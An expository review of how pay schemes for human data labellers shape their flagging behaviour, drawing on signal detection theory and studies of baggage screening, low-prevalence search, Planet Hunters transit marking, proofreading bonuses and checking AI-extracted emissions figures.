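The formula for L adds the reward for a hit to the loss for a miss, so only their total affects L. Madhavan, Lacson and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Incentive Framing on Training and Transfer of Learning*, tested whether people treat the two as interchangeable. They had 75 people, in five groups of 15, search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. One bag in five contained a weapon. One group gained 350 points for a hit and lost 50 for a miss. Another gained 50 for a hit and lost 350 for a miss. Both groups lost 24 points for a false alarm and gained one for correctly passing a safe bag. L is 0.25 for both groups, so a screener in either should flag any bag with more than a 6% chance of containing a weapon. A third group gained or lost one point for every answer, which gives an L of 4 and a threshold of 50%.

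During training, the group with large rewards for hits behaved as if L were 0.67, the group with large penalties for misses as if it were 0.99, and the balanced group as if it were 1.08. (The paper labels these numbers as criteria, but the hit and false-alarm rates it reports for another group fit only if the numbers are values of L.) All three groups were far from the optimum. The first two should have behaved alike, but the group rewarded for hits raised more false alarms while finding about as many weapons.

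This suggests that a bonus scheme that penalizes misses might produce fewer false alarms than one that rewards hits by the same amount. The groups were small, though, and the pay was not tied to the points. The researchers told participants that a higher score would earn a bonus of up to $6, but actually paid 50 cents for each block of 30 bags in which at least half the answers were right.

The following day, the same people looked for new weapons without earning points. In the group that had trained with large rewards for hits, sensitivity fell from 0.75 to 0.05, which is close to guessing. Sensitivity fell slightly more in the group that had trained without points, from 1.53 to 0.69, but those people could still tell armed bags from safe ones to some extent. The group rewarded for hits had the lowest sensitivity of the five groups on both days. This hints that people may learn less about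 what they are looking for when hits earn a large bonus, which would matter to a customer who needs raters to find faults that change over time.

### When faults are rare, people miss more of them

Most faults that raters look for are rare, and people tend to miss rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that miss rates can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% just because the targets become rarer. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for a letter among other letters, a weapon in a bag or a tumour on a scan. Each comparison was between a rare target, usually present in 2% to 5% of images, and one present in about half.

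On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.1. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. They could see the rare targets as well as the common ones but wanted more evidence before reporting them. Radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect at least as reliably as novices.

The true effect is probably smaller than reported. Small studies reported more extreme shifts than large ones, which suggests that less extreme results may have gone unpublished. The researchers also found about 140 comparisons that met their criteria but could get usable data for fewer than half.

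The shift was larger when people learnt after every image whether they were right. When most images contain no target, most of that feedback confirms a "no", which may teach people to expect no target. Feedback given only after a block of images had no clear effect, but all the evidence came from one publication. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies overstate the problem for workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right.

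In some tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect. When people sort items along a continuous scale and one category becomes rarer, they start to include in it borderline items they used to leave out. Caruso and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change and describe it mainly in sorting tasks. Judging whether a comment is toxic seems closer to those tasks than to searching for a gun in a suitcase. A rater who gets no feedback might therefore flag too much because faults are rare, even if her pay doesn't depend on her flags.

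### Paying for rare finds

Navalpakkam and colleagues found that higher rewards for detection restored people's performance on rare targets. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, got a weaker result. In each of their experiments, 36 people looked for three household objects, only one of which could appear at a time. One object made up 70% of appearances, another 20% and the last 10%. In one experiment, finding any of the three earned two points. In another, the most common object earned one point, the middle one two and the rarest seven. Points bought lottery tickets, and only answers given within a second counted.

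When every object earned the same points, the odds of missing the rarest were about seven times the odds of missing the most common. When the rarest earned more, they were about four times as high. The researchers had chosen the points so that the rarest and most common objects were worth the same overall (0.1 × 7 and 0.7 × 1), so people who went purely by expected value would have missed them equally often. The comparison has weaknesses, since it was between two separate groups and the researchers decided on it after seeing the results. Half the displays contained one of the three objects, so people had no general reason to expect an empty display. Part of the improvement may have come from looking for the high-scoring object first, not from accepting weaker evidence for it.

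Feedback that emphasizes misses can lead people to flag more even without extra pay. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment with mammograms in which exaggerated feedback about misses led people to call too many images suspicious, rather than too few as usual. In other experiments, a short series of images with many targets and full feedback made people more willing to report targets in the long series of mostly empty images that followed. Customers could do much the same by putting more faults among the gold items, which researchers have tried with raters in a field experiment.

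Whether missing rare faults is a bias depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, a rater should require more evidence when faults are rare. But customers who look for rare faults usually consider a miss worse. A score that favours recall may therefore first move raters closer to the threshold these customers want, and lead them to flag too much only if it moves them past that threshold.

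For example, suppose the rater with a d′ of 1.81 has a customer who would accept three false alarms to catch one more fault, but who pays her as if nine were acceptable. If she behaved like the people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, she would make three quarters of the shift warranted by the base rate and a third of the shift warranted by the payoffs.

| | Criterion | Right flags | Wrong flags |
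|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes pay the same, perfect response | 1.22 | 38 | 15 |
| What the customer wants | 0.61 | 62 | 59 |
| Pay favours hits nine to one, perfect response | 0.00 | 82 | 165 |
| Pay favours hits nine to one, response as in the experiment | 0.51 | 65 | 71 |

In theory, this pay scheme should produce nearly three times as many false alarms as the customer wants. If raters shift only part of the way, she gets almost exactly the labels she wanted. Nobody has shown that raters shift by these fractions, and a rater who learnt the scheme over several weeks might shift much further. But a formula for the best threshold is not enough to show that a recall-weighted score has led to too many flags.

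### From dots and suitcases to labels

Like labellers, people in these experiments judge doubtful items one after another and earn small sums for being right. Some also come from the same platforms as labellers. In the luggage and X-ray tasks, as in labelling, faults are rare and costly.

Zheng and colleagues' participants saw the dots for less than a third of a second, while a rater can reread a chatbot's answer or look something up. A recall bonus might lead her to search more carefully, which would raise her hit rate without a matching rise in her false-alarm rate (higher sensitivity, in signal detection terms). The participants also chose between left and right, so neither answer took more work or amounted to an accusation. A rater who has to explain each flag may need more persuading to flag.

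In laboratory studies, experimenters usually announce fixed point payoffs, as they did for the dots and the suitcases. Under an F score, the value of a flag changes with the rater's other flags, and she may never see the formula, which should weaken her response. But a rater may also spend months under one score and lose her work if it drops, which could strengthen her response. Participants in these studies had only an hour or two and a few dollars at stake.

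The experimenter also knows the right answer to every item and can score them all. Participants have no gold items to recognise and no other raters to imitate, so answering differently is almost the only way they can raise their score. These experiments can show how far people lower their criterion for money, but they offer almost no chance to observe gaming.

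## Paying by the mark, by the item or by the hour

In the laboratory experiments, people earned points for right answers, which is only possible when somebody knows the right answers. Most customers who pay for labels don't know them, so they often pay for something they can count without checking the labels, such as marks made, items finished or hours worked.

Suppose drawing a mark takes a rater k cents' worth of effort. If the customer pays w cents per mark and never checks, she gains from each mark as long as w is more than k, even when she is certain the mark is wrong. If the customer pays by the item, a mark takes the same effort but earns her nothing, so she would do best to mark nothing and move on. Hourly pay covers the time a mark takes, so she neither gains nor loses by drawing one and can set her threshold for marking wherever the instructions or her own judgment suggest. However,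 she would earn the same hourly pay if she did no work.

Hourly pay seems to be rare in research. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (2019) found that 34% of the papers it covered paid up to ten cents per annotation, 5% paid more than that, and 3% paid by the hour. Of the rest, 24% used volunteers and 34% didn't mention pay. Some projects combine several ways of paying. The raters in *CRACKS* (2024), who marked breaks in rock layers on seismic images, got 12 cents per image, a rate that rose towards the end of the job, and a dollar for each batch in which their marks were consistent enough. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) describes paying five cents per text plus 17 cents for each minute the text should take to read. Longer texts therefore paid more, but a rater could still earn more per hour by hurrying.

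### The Planet Hunters experiment

The most direct comparison of the three ways of paying comes from astronomy. When a planet passes in front of its star, an event called a transit, the star dims slightly for a few hours. In the Planet Hunters project, volunteers look for transits in light curves (graphs of stars' brightness) from the Kepler space telescope. They draw a box around each dip that looks like a transit. Many dips are hard to see because the measurements are noisy and stars also vary in brightness on their own.

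Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, gave this task to paid raters on Amazon's marketplace. They used 1,000 light curves, each covering about 35 days. The Planet Hunters team had inserted up to six simulated transits into each of 250 curves, so the right answers were known. The other 750 had no known transits. A mark counted as right if its centre lay inside a transit.

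The researchers randomly assigned each rater to be paid by the mark, by the curve or by the minute. A banner on the screen showed her pay scheme and her earnings so far. Accuracy had no effect on pay. To block the crudest ways of exploiting each scheme, the researchers made everyone spend at least five seconds on each curve, allowed at most eight marks per curve, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. Nobody could work for more than an hour or on more than 200 curves.

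The researchers first ran a pilot, using the volunteers' records to set rates that should have paid $4.80 an hour under any of the schemes: 4.53 cents per mark, 5.57 cents per curve or 8 cents per minute. But paid raters worked much faster than volunteers, and those paid per mark also marked more. Raters paid per mark averaged $10.99 an hour, with some making over $30, while those paid per curve averaged $8.06. Raters began comparing their earnings on web forums. Because wages differed so much, the researchers couldn't tell whether the basis of pay or the amount was changing people's work.

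For the main experiment, they cut the rates to 1.97 cents per mark and 3.31 cents per curve, recruited new raters and asked them not to discuss the task. Average wages were $4.80 an hour for raters paid by the mark or by the minute, and $5.58 for those paid by the curve. The 356 raters worked through over 17,000 light curves. The cost per curve in the table follows from the rates.

| Basis of pay | Marks per curve | Precision | Recall | Seconds per curve | Cost per curve |
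|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the mark | 1.897 | 0.635 | 0.485 | 28 | 3.7 cents |
| By the curve | 1.384 | 0.660 | 0.454 | 21 | 3.3 cents |
| By the minute | 1.348 | 0.713 | 0.497 | 35 | 4.6 cents |
| Unpaid volunteers | 1.250 | 0.656 | 0.518 | about 50 | none |

(The volunteers had used a slightly different interface and may have answered extra questions, so their times aren't comparable.)

Paying by the mark produced about 40% more marks than paying by the minute, but no higher recall. Paying by the minute scored better even on F2, which gives recall more weight than precision (0.53 against 0.51).

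The precision figures probably understate the difference. Only a quarter of the curves had transits, at most six each, so the average was at most 1.5 transits per curve. At a recall of 0.485, raters on per-mark pay found at most about 0.73 transits per curve but made 1.9 marks, so their precision over the whole set could hardly have been above 0.38. The published 0.635 therefore seems to leave out marks on curves without transits. If the recall figures hold for the whole set, nearly all the extra marks were wrong, and raters on per-mark pay made 45% to 95% more wrong marks per curve than raters on per-minute pay.

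The amount paid per mark seems to have mattered much less than the basis of payment. The researchers cut the rate by more than half between the pilot and the main experiment, but the average number of marks fell only from 1.96 to 1.90. The two groups were made up of different people, so the comparison is rough.

Raters paid by the minute were idle for 15% of their time, compared with about 10% in the other two groups. But they spent most of their extra time working. Excluding idle time, they spent roughly 30 seconds on each curve, compared with 19 for raters paid by the curve.

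### Easy and hard transits

Mao and colleagues also split the simulated curves into four levels of difficulty, based on how deep the dip was relative to the noise. The dip was about five times as deep as the noise at the easiest level and about as deep as the noise at the hardest. Paying by the mark gave lower precision than paying by the minute at every level, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the hardest.

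Recall was less uniform. On the easiest curves, raters on per-minute pay found the most transits by a wide margin. On the hardest curves, the volunteers and the raters on per-mark pay found the most transits, and raters on per-curve pay found far fewer.

A lower threshold alone would explain the results on the hard curves but not on the easy ones, because a rater who accepts weaker evidence should still mark every obvious dip. Raters paid by the mark missed some obvious dips that raters paid by the minute caught, so they probably also looked less carefully. That fits with their spending seven seconds less on each curve. For finding faint transits, pay by the mark clearly beat pay by the curve, but the paper reports no test of whether it also beat pay by the minute.

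### Seeing more without lying

In theory, a rater paid per mark should have drawn the maximum of eight boxes on every curve, which would have earned her about $6.20 over an average session of 39 curves. The raters actually earned about $1.50, because they made fewer than two marks per curve. They made more marks than raters paid by the minute, but the increase was about a twelfth of what it would have taken to reach the maximum.

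Mao and colleagues had expected something similar, suggesting that raters paid per mark may "see" more transits without being openly dishonest, since nobody can be sure whether a small dip is a planet or noise. The results are compatible with this. Adding random boxes would hardly have helped raters find faint transits, because a ten-hour transit takes up only about 1% of a 35-day curve. At least some of their marks on the hardest curves must therefore have come from examining the curves. But nobody asked the raters how confident they were in each mark, and a few people padding heavily among many honest ones would produce a similar average.

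Raters may also have held back because they thought someone might check their work. In an exit survey, a sizeable share said they had stopped because they were unsure of the quality of their work. Some feared that the researchers would reject it, which would have lowered the approval rate they needed to get other jobs. Others didn't want to hand in bad data. Few mentioned reaching an earnings target. A customer who became known for accepting everything might get many more marks than these researchers did.

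The cap did little to stop this sort of over-marking. It limited the damage from someone who marks everything, but a rater who goes from one mark to two never reaches it. It still allowed eight wrong marks on an empty curve, and it couldn't have been much lower, because a cap below six would have reduced recall on the curves with the most transits. The researchers could work out the largest possible number of transits because they had excluded planets that orbit in less than five days, but a customer who wants every name in an email has no such figure.

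### Paying only for names that others marked too

Lawson and colleagues first paid raters by the item to highlight names in emails. In a small trial at three cents per email, some raters clicked "no entities" every time, and many others highlighted only the first one or two names. The researchers thought some might have misunderstood the instructions, but mainly blamed the fee, which was the same however many names a rater found.

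The planet raters paid per curve didn't skimp on marks in this way. They made slightly more marks than those paid per minute, though less accurately. They may have had less reason to skimp, because most light curves need no marks and none needs more than six, so marking them properly takes little extra time. An email full of names takes much longer to label well than badly.

Lawson and colleagues then cut the base pay to one cent and added bonuses for names that, in most cases, a majority of raters had marked. Each job covered one kind of name. Raters completed 169,156 jobs over about three months in 2008. Most emails went to between four and seven raters for each kind of name.

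The researchers scored the raters against the names that had earned bonuses. The ranges in the table cover four collections of emails.

| Kind of name | Bonus | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 cent | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| Places | 2 cents | 0.38 to 0.69 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| Organisations | 2 cents | 0.33 to 0.56 | 0.63 to 0.74 |

Recall was high, at least for people and places. But many of the marks on organisations earned nothing, and raters kept making them. The threshold formula predicts this when a mark can earn two cents and risks only a moment's effort. Organisations may also be harder to identify than people, so the larger bonus isn't necessarily the cause.

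The bonuses averaged between 0.7 and 1.8 cents per job, so a typical job under the new scheme paid 1.7 to 2.8 cents, less than the three cents in the trial. If raters marked more names, higher overall pay wasn't the reason.

It is uncertain whether they did, because the researchers didn't randomly assign raters to the two schemes and published no recall figure for the flat-pay trial. They also kept improving the interface and the instructions, and sent raters daily summaries of their bonuses. They had no expert answers for these emails, so a name that most raters missed doesn't count as missed in the table, and true recall was probably lower.

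Lawson and colleagues saw another sign of success in their most active raters. Nine of the ten who did the most jobs had a recall above 80%, while an earlier project on the same marketplace had found that the busiest raters did worse. But 100 people did three quarters of the work, so the agreed answers used to score them were largely their own, which inflates their recall. Raters who seldom agreed with the others also earned little and had reason to leave. The project shows that paying for agreed names can produce a large and useful set of labels, but not that paying by the name raised recall.

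### A later test with faces

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked raters to draw a box around every face in 140 photographs with between 1 and 14 faces each. All their payment schemes were meant to pay about four cents per face on average. The score was the average overlap between each true face and the rater's box, from 0 to 100, with 0 for a missed face. Boxes drawn where there was no face didn't lower the score, so, like recall, it favours raters who mark freely.

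| Basis of pay | Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cents for images with up to 7 faces, 44 cents for the rest | 73.7 | 183 |
| 4 cents times the true number of faces, fixed in advance | 69.1 | 227 |
| 4 cents guaranteed, then a bonus to bring the total to 4 cents per correct box | 59.5 | 243 |

Paying for each correct box produced the worst results, even on a measure that should have favoured it. Hettiachchi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the low guaranteed price. For a photograph with 12 faces, more than 80% of the money depended on a bonus that the rater had to trust a stranger to pay. Under the second scheme, raters could see the price of each image and chose the crowded, better-paid ones first. Those who worked out the rate could also divide the price by four cents to learn how many faces to find. Raters under this scheme still did worse than those on the two flat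 prices.

The results need some caution because each scheme had its own pool of raters, who could label as many images as they liked. A few careless people could therefore lower the quality of a whole group's labels. Only 24 people produced all the labels under the two flat prices.

In this experiment, raters found a smaller share of the faces as images became more crowded, much as the email raters had stopped after a name or two. This happened under every pay scheme, including the two that paid more for more faces, so flat pay can't be the only reason people miss things in crowded items. They may get tired, or lose track of what they have already marked.

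How often workers are paid can matter, as well as what they are paid for. In *Pay It Backward*, Ikeda and Bernstein compared payment after each task with payment after every ten and found that paying after each task reduced productivity. But they counted finished tasks, so we can't infer much about label quality from their result.

### Choosing a basis

On this evidence, paying by the hour suits a customer who will use the marks as delivered and needs few of them to be wrong. In the planet experiment, paying by the minute cost 40% more per curve than paying by the curve, and precision was five points higher and recall four points higher.

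The customer could instead pay by the item and use the savings to have some curves marked twice. For what 100 curves cost by the minute, she could pay by the curve to have all 100 marked and 40 of them marked again by someone else. If raters missed transits independently, keeping every mark would raise recall from 0.45 to about 0.55. The real gain would be smaller because faint transits are hard for everyone to spot, and she would also be keeping both raters' wrong marks. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* took this approach much further, paying each rater a flat six cents per abstract and using 15 raters on each, for a total of 90 cents per abstract.

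Paying by the item works best when items take about equally long, or when the customer can sort them into price bands beforehand. It also needs some check on quality. Mao and colleagues cite Lazear's study of a company that replaced car windscreens, where output rose by 44% after it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. That company had a policy to discourage shoddy work, and a badly fitted windscreen is much easier to notice than a missed transit.

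Paying by the mark makes sense only if the number of things to mark varies widely, a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, and someone will remove incorrect marks afterwards. Even then, the face experiment suggests guaranteeing decent pay for each item and keeping the payment per mark small.

Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that labelling firms that charge by the hour may still set their raters quotas, as call centres do. An hourly-paid rater with a quota has the same reason to hurry as one paid by the item, and she may lose her job if she doesn't. A customer who chooses such a firm for careful work should ask what the quota is.

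## Bonuses for reaching a quality target

Some customers pay a fixed bonus to every rater whose work reaches a set standard, such as finding 75% of the faults, instead of paying a little more for each mark. Kaur and colleagues list this as one of two common ways to turn performance into pay. The other is a bonus that grows as performance improves. Liu and colleagues analyse a similar contract, in which raters who compare chatbot answers earn a fixed bonus for passing a test.

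### What a doubtful mark is worth

Under a points scheme, a flag gains or loses the rater the same number of points whatever else she has flagged. When a bonus depends on reaching a cut-off, a flag matters only if it changes her chance of reaching it.

Suppose a customer pays $1 to any rater who finds at least 15 faults in a text. The text contains 20, but the rater doesn't know that. She is sure of 13 and has 12 other possible faults, each with a 30% chance of being real.

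| Doubtful marks added | Expected false marks | Chance of the bonus | Chance if 75% of her marks must also be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

The rater cannot get the bonus if she submits only the marks she is sure of. If she adds all 12 doubtful marks, she very probably gets it, but only about two thirds of her marks are right. She would have left out all 12 under a scheme that added a point for each right mark and subtracted one for each wrong mark.

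The value of each doubtful mark to her depends on how many she has already added. One alone is worth nothing, because she needs two more right marks to pass. The fourth raises her chance of passing by 13 percentage points, so it is worth 13 cents, while the twelfth is worth less than 3 cents. If she values the effort of each mark at five cents, she should add nine.

A rater who is already sure of 15 faults has no reason to add another mark, even one that is 90% likely to be right. A rater who is sure of only eight would have a 4% chance of the bonus after adding 12 doubtful marks, so she may not add them. The same cut-off can therefore lead to too many flags from raters just short of it and too few from raters who have passed it.

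The last column of the table shows the case where the customer also sets a precision target. The rater's best plan is now to add seven doubtful marks, about five of which will be wrong. An eighth would bring her total to 21 marks, 16 of which would have to be right, so she would need three of the doubtful marks to be right instead of two. If the customer requires 90% precision, her best plan is to add three doubtful marks, which gives her only a 22% chance of the bonus.

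A precision target limits false marks without penalizing each one. A rater who is sure of 15 marks could add five wrong ones and still meet the 75% target. Precision is also harder to check than recall. A customer can measure recall by planting faults in a text, but to measure precision she needs to know that the text contained no other faults.

### The proofreading experiment

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested a cut-off bonus on 1,000 raters from Amazon's marketplace. Each rater earned 50 cents for proofreading an article of 500 to 700 words, to which the researchers had added 20 common spelling mistakes. For each mistake, raters typed the line number, the misspelled word and the correct spelling.

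After raters accepted the job, the researchers randomly assigned them to receive no bonus, an extra dollar whatever they did, or an extra dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other raters had found. Raters working towards the target found an average of 1.3 more typos than those who got no bonus, an increase in recall of about 6.5 percentage points. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided, after a correction for multiple comparisons).

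The unconditional dollar also raised the average by 1.3 typos. But including base pay, it cost $1.50 per rater, while the conditional bonus cost $0.97 because just under half the raters earned it.

The study does not show whether the bonus also produced more false corrections, because Ho and colleagues counted only the true typos that raters found, not the correct words they wrongly listed. The rule announced to raters had no penalty for wrong entries, but raters had little temptation to add them, because a common misspelling is usually obvious once someone notices it and each entry needed a correction. Doubtful marks like the 12 in the worked example would be much easier to find in a task such as flagging rude comments.

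A second experiment gives better evidence that a bonus can improve the work itself. Raters judged whether the images in each of 20 pairs matched. Ten pairs were identical and ten had small differences. The researchers assigned 200 people to each of four pay schemes. Those who could earn $1 for getting 80% of the pairs right gave more correct answers than any other group, including two groups who got the extra dollar unconditionally.

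Here a false alarm lowered a rater's score as much as a miss. A rater who called every pair different would have got only half of them right, and one who found no difference would usually have lowered her score by claiming one. The improvement therefore probably came from raters looking more carefully.

### Where to set the cut-off

In a further round of proofreading, Ho and colleagues offered different raters $1 for finding at least 5 typos, or for finding 25%, 75% or 100% of the typos that others had found. Raters with the 75% target found 1.2 more typos than those without a bonus. Raters with the 25% target found 1.1 more, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.082). The 100% target produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some raters thought it was out of reach and gave up.

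The first two targets were practically the same, since 25% of 20 typos is five. Yet raters who were told "5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than raters who were told "25%", which works out to about 0.8 fewer than raters with no bonus. They didn't stop reading earlier, as the line numbers of their entries show. Perhaps they took five as the amount of work the customer wanted, while raters given a percentage didn't know how many typos there were and looked for more to be safe.

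Uncertainty about the cut-off also changes the value of a doubtful mark. Suppose a rater has found at least ten faults and thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be any number from 11 to 20. Each further right mark then raises her chance of a $1 bonus by ten percentage points, so a mark that is 30% likely to be right is worth three cents. The bonus works like a payment of ten cents per right mark, with no penalty for wrong ones. Hiding the cut-off may get more effort out of raters who would otherwise stop once they reached it, but it also gives them a reason to keep adding doubtful marks.

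Ho and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus, offering 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 for reaching the 75% target. The 5-cent bonus had no visible effect. Across the whole range, an extra dollar was associated with finding 1.4 more typos, and most of the gain came before the bonus reached $1.

### A bonus combined with feedback

Hettiachchi and colleagues added a cut-off bonus to their face-marking task. About one photograph in five was a gold item. After submitting one of these, raters saw the correct boxes, how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, and their average accuracy. The researchers call these items "visible gold" because raters learn afterwards that they were tests.

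One group saw a warning that they could lose future work if their accuracy on the gold photographs was poor, although the researchers didn't block anyone. Another group could earn a bonus on each image by keeping their accuracy above a stated threshold. The bonus was half the normal price, or 8 cents on the 16-cent images and 22 cents on the 44-cent ones.

| Scheme | Score out of 100 | Seconds per image |
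|---|---|---|
| No gold photographs | 73.7 | 183 |
| Visible gold with a warning | 75.5 | 168 |
| Visible gold with a bonus | 74.7 | 194 |
| Visible gold, improved version | 79.3 | 168 |

The bonus did no better than the warning, and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). So even a generous bonus may add little for raters who already get detailed feedback and worry about losing work.

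The improved version combined a bonus with several other changes. A banner showed raters their running accuracy and pay tier. Anyone who failed a gold photograph immediately got another, and the system blocked raters who failed three in a row if their average was also too low. The score rose most on the most crowded photographs, where raters usually miss faces. Because all the changes were made together, nobody can say how much the bonus contributed. Some of the gain may also have come from a change in who did the work, since many raters in the visible gold groups left after a few images.

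As in the proofreading study, the results cannot show whether raters drew too many boxes, because stray boxes didn't lower the score and the paper reports recall without precision. A rater who watched the banner closely could have learnt that extra boxes weren't penalised.

### When a bonus changes nothing

Ho and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which a rater chooses how good to make her work, and her expected gain is

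base pay × chance of acceptance + bonus × chance of reaching the cut-off − cost of the effort

The rater guesses both chances herself, and both rise with the quality of her work. A bonus changes her work only if better work noticeably raises her chance of earning it and the bonus is worth the extra effort to her. The model treats quality as a single scale from bad to good, so it cannot represent a rater who finds more faults by flagging more items, including more sound ones. It can therefore explain when raters try harder, but not when they flag too much.

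A bonus can help only if the task is effort-responsive, meaning that people do it better when they work harder. The researchers used time as a rough measure of effort. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in image comparison.

They found no such link in two other tasks, and bonuses had no clear effect there either. In one, 220 raters copied out handwriting. Those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little to improve. In the other, 400 raters transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, but a bonus for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% didn't raise it, probably because extra money doesn't help people understand words they can't make out.

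Ho and colleagues therefore advise customers to run a small pilot at flat pay and plot time against quality before they offer a bonus. Because raters choose how long to spend, the link might partly reflect other differences between slower and faster raters. A customer worried about over-inclusion should also plot false alarms, because the count of faults found would also rise if slower raters simply flagged more. *Counting on Consensus* adds that the effect of a bonus also depends on how clear the criteria for good work are.

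A bonus can also be too small. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen financial or social schemes for raters analysing material for social scientists. Most had weak effects. According to Ho and colleagues, only four of the schemes tied pay to performance, and the bonus was three cents on top of base pay of 30 cents.

Size may not be the whole explanation. One of those four schemes, which penalised raters for disagreeing with others, did produce a clear difference. Shaw and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved when raters had money at stake and also had to think about how their peers would answer. With fourteen schemes, one or two could stand out by luck. If the effect is real, a few cents can matter when the rule changes what raters think about, though raters can also game a rule that pays for agreement.

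Very small bonuses might do harm. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered fewer IQ questions correctly for a tiny payment than for none, possibly because the payment weakened their own wish to do well. Ho and colleagues also cite a study by Yin, Chen and Sun in which bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents on a one-cent task all produced similar work. That study had no group without a bonus, so even the 4-cent bonus may have been enough to get all the effort people were willing to give.

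Fear of rejection can also make a bonus unnecessary, because customers on Amazon's marketplace can refuse to pay for poor work. In the first proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues promised half the raters in each group that they would be paid if they found at least one typo, and put the first typo near the top of the article. Among raters with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer typos on average, a drop slightly larger than the gain from the bonus. The promise made no clear difference among raters working towards the 75% target, probably because they could expect the customer to accept their work if they reached it.

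Flat pay on such a platform therefore already has a cut-off, which is the lowest quality the rater thinks the customer will accept. This would explain why the unconditional dollar helped, since raters who expected more money had more to lose from a rejection. It could also affect how readily they flag, because raters who think customers reject work for missed items have a reason to add doubtful marks even without a bonus. The email raters who lost their pay for marking no names would have learnt that customers do this.

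### Checking an AI system's answers

A much larger experiment found no benefit from a bonus. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong.

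Everyone earned £1.95, and the researchers told a random half that the most accurate 10% would get a further 75p. The offer slightly increased the number of flags, including false ones, but made no meaningful difference to accuracy, the share of wrong figures that people missed, or the share of correct figures that they flagged.

The bonus was much smaller relative to pay than the one in the proofreading study. One person in ten won it, so it was worth 7.5p on average, about 4% of the basic pay. The proofreading bonus averaged 47 cents for people earning 50 cents. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the bonus too small or out of reach. They also suspect that many were already doing their best, since some wrote to say they enjoyed the work, and people often took longer than the researchers had expected.

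Difficulty probably mattered as well. People caught 82% of figures with a misspelled or invented number, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about what counts as a company's emissions. Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. When the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, slower people were somewhat more accurate, but they also flagged more correct figures. So trying harder may bring extra false alarms even when nobody is paid to flag more.

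This is the only bonus experiment described here that reports false alarms separately, but it is a poor test of what a recall target does. The bonus depended on accuracy, which false alarms and misses lower equally, so it gave people no reason to flag a figure they thought was probably right.

The effort of flagging also affected how readily people flagged. Half the participants had to type the right figure, for no extra pay, whenever they marked one as wrong. They flagged fewer figures than those who only had to click, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was much the same (68%, against 66% for those who only clicked). The threshold formula predicts fewer flags when each one takes more effort. In the proofreading study, every entry required a correction, which may have discouraged doubtful entries in the same way.

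Attitudes to AI, which some raters had reported in a survey a week earlier, also predicted performance, and did so better than age, sex or ethnicity. Sceptics flagged more figures, rightly and wrongly, and were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. A customer who compares false-alarm rates under two bonus schemes therefore needs to assign raters to the schemes at random. Otherwise, any difference may be due to the raters' attitudes to AI rather than the bonuses.

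## Telling a lenient rater from one who games the score

A customer whose gold items all contain faults can't detect false alarms. Ho and colleagues couldn't detect them from their count of planted typos either. On such items, a rater who flags everything gets the same full marks as a rater who never makes a mistake. An audit therefore has to start with clean gold items, which the customer knows have no faults.

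Clean items are harder to prepare than faulty ones, because an answer that seems clean may still have a fault nobody has found, whereas a planted fault is certain to be there. If 5% of the supposedly clean items are faulty, a perfect rater will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 5%. Some clean items should also look suspicious, because only a rater who isn't looking would flag an obviously sound one.

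### Three raters with the same recall

The customer can then estimate each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate. She can use these to estimate the rater's sensitivity (how well the rater tells faulty items from sound ones) and criterion (how much evidence the rater wants before flagging). Suppose a batch of 1,000 items contains 100 faulty ones, and three raters each find 90% of the faulty items.

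| Rater | Recall | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 | 135 | 0.67 |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 360 | 0.25 |
| Uninformative | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −1.28 | 900 | 0.10 |

A customer who paid for recall alone would pay all three the same. The lenient rater, whose bonus changed in the earlier example, would produce much cleaner labels at her old cut-off, with a recall of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. But she is less able than the first rater. If she cut her false-alarm rate to 0.05, her recall would be only 0.56. The uninformative rater flags nine items in ten whether or not they are faulty, so a stricter cut-off wouldn't make her labels more informative.

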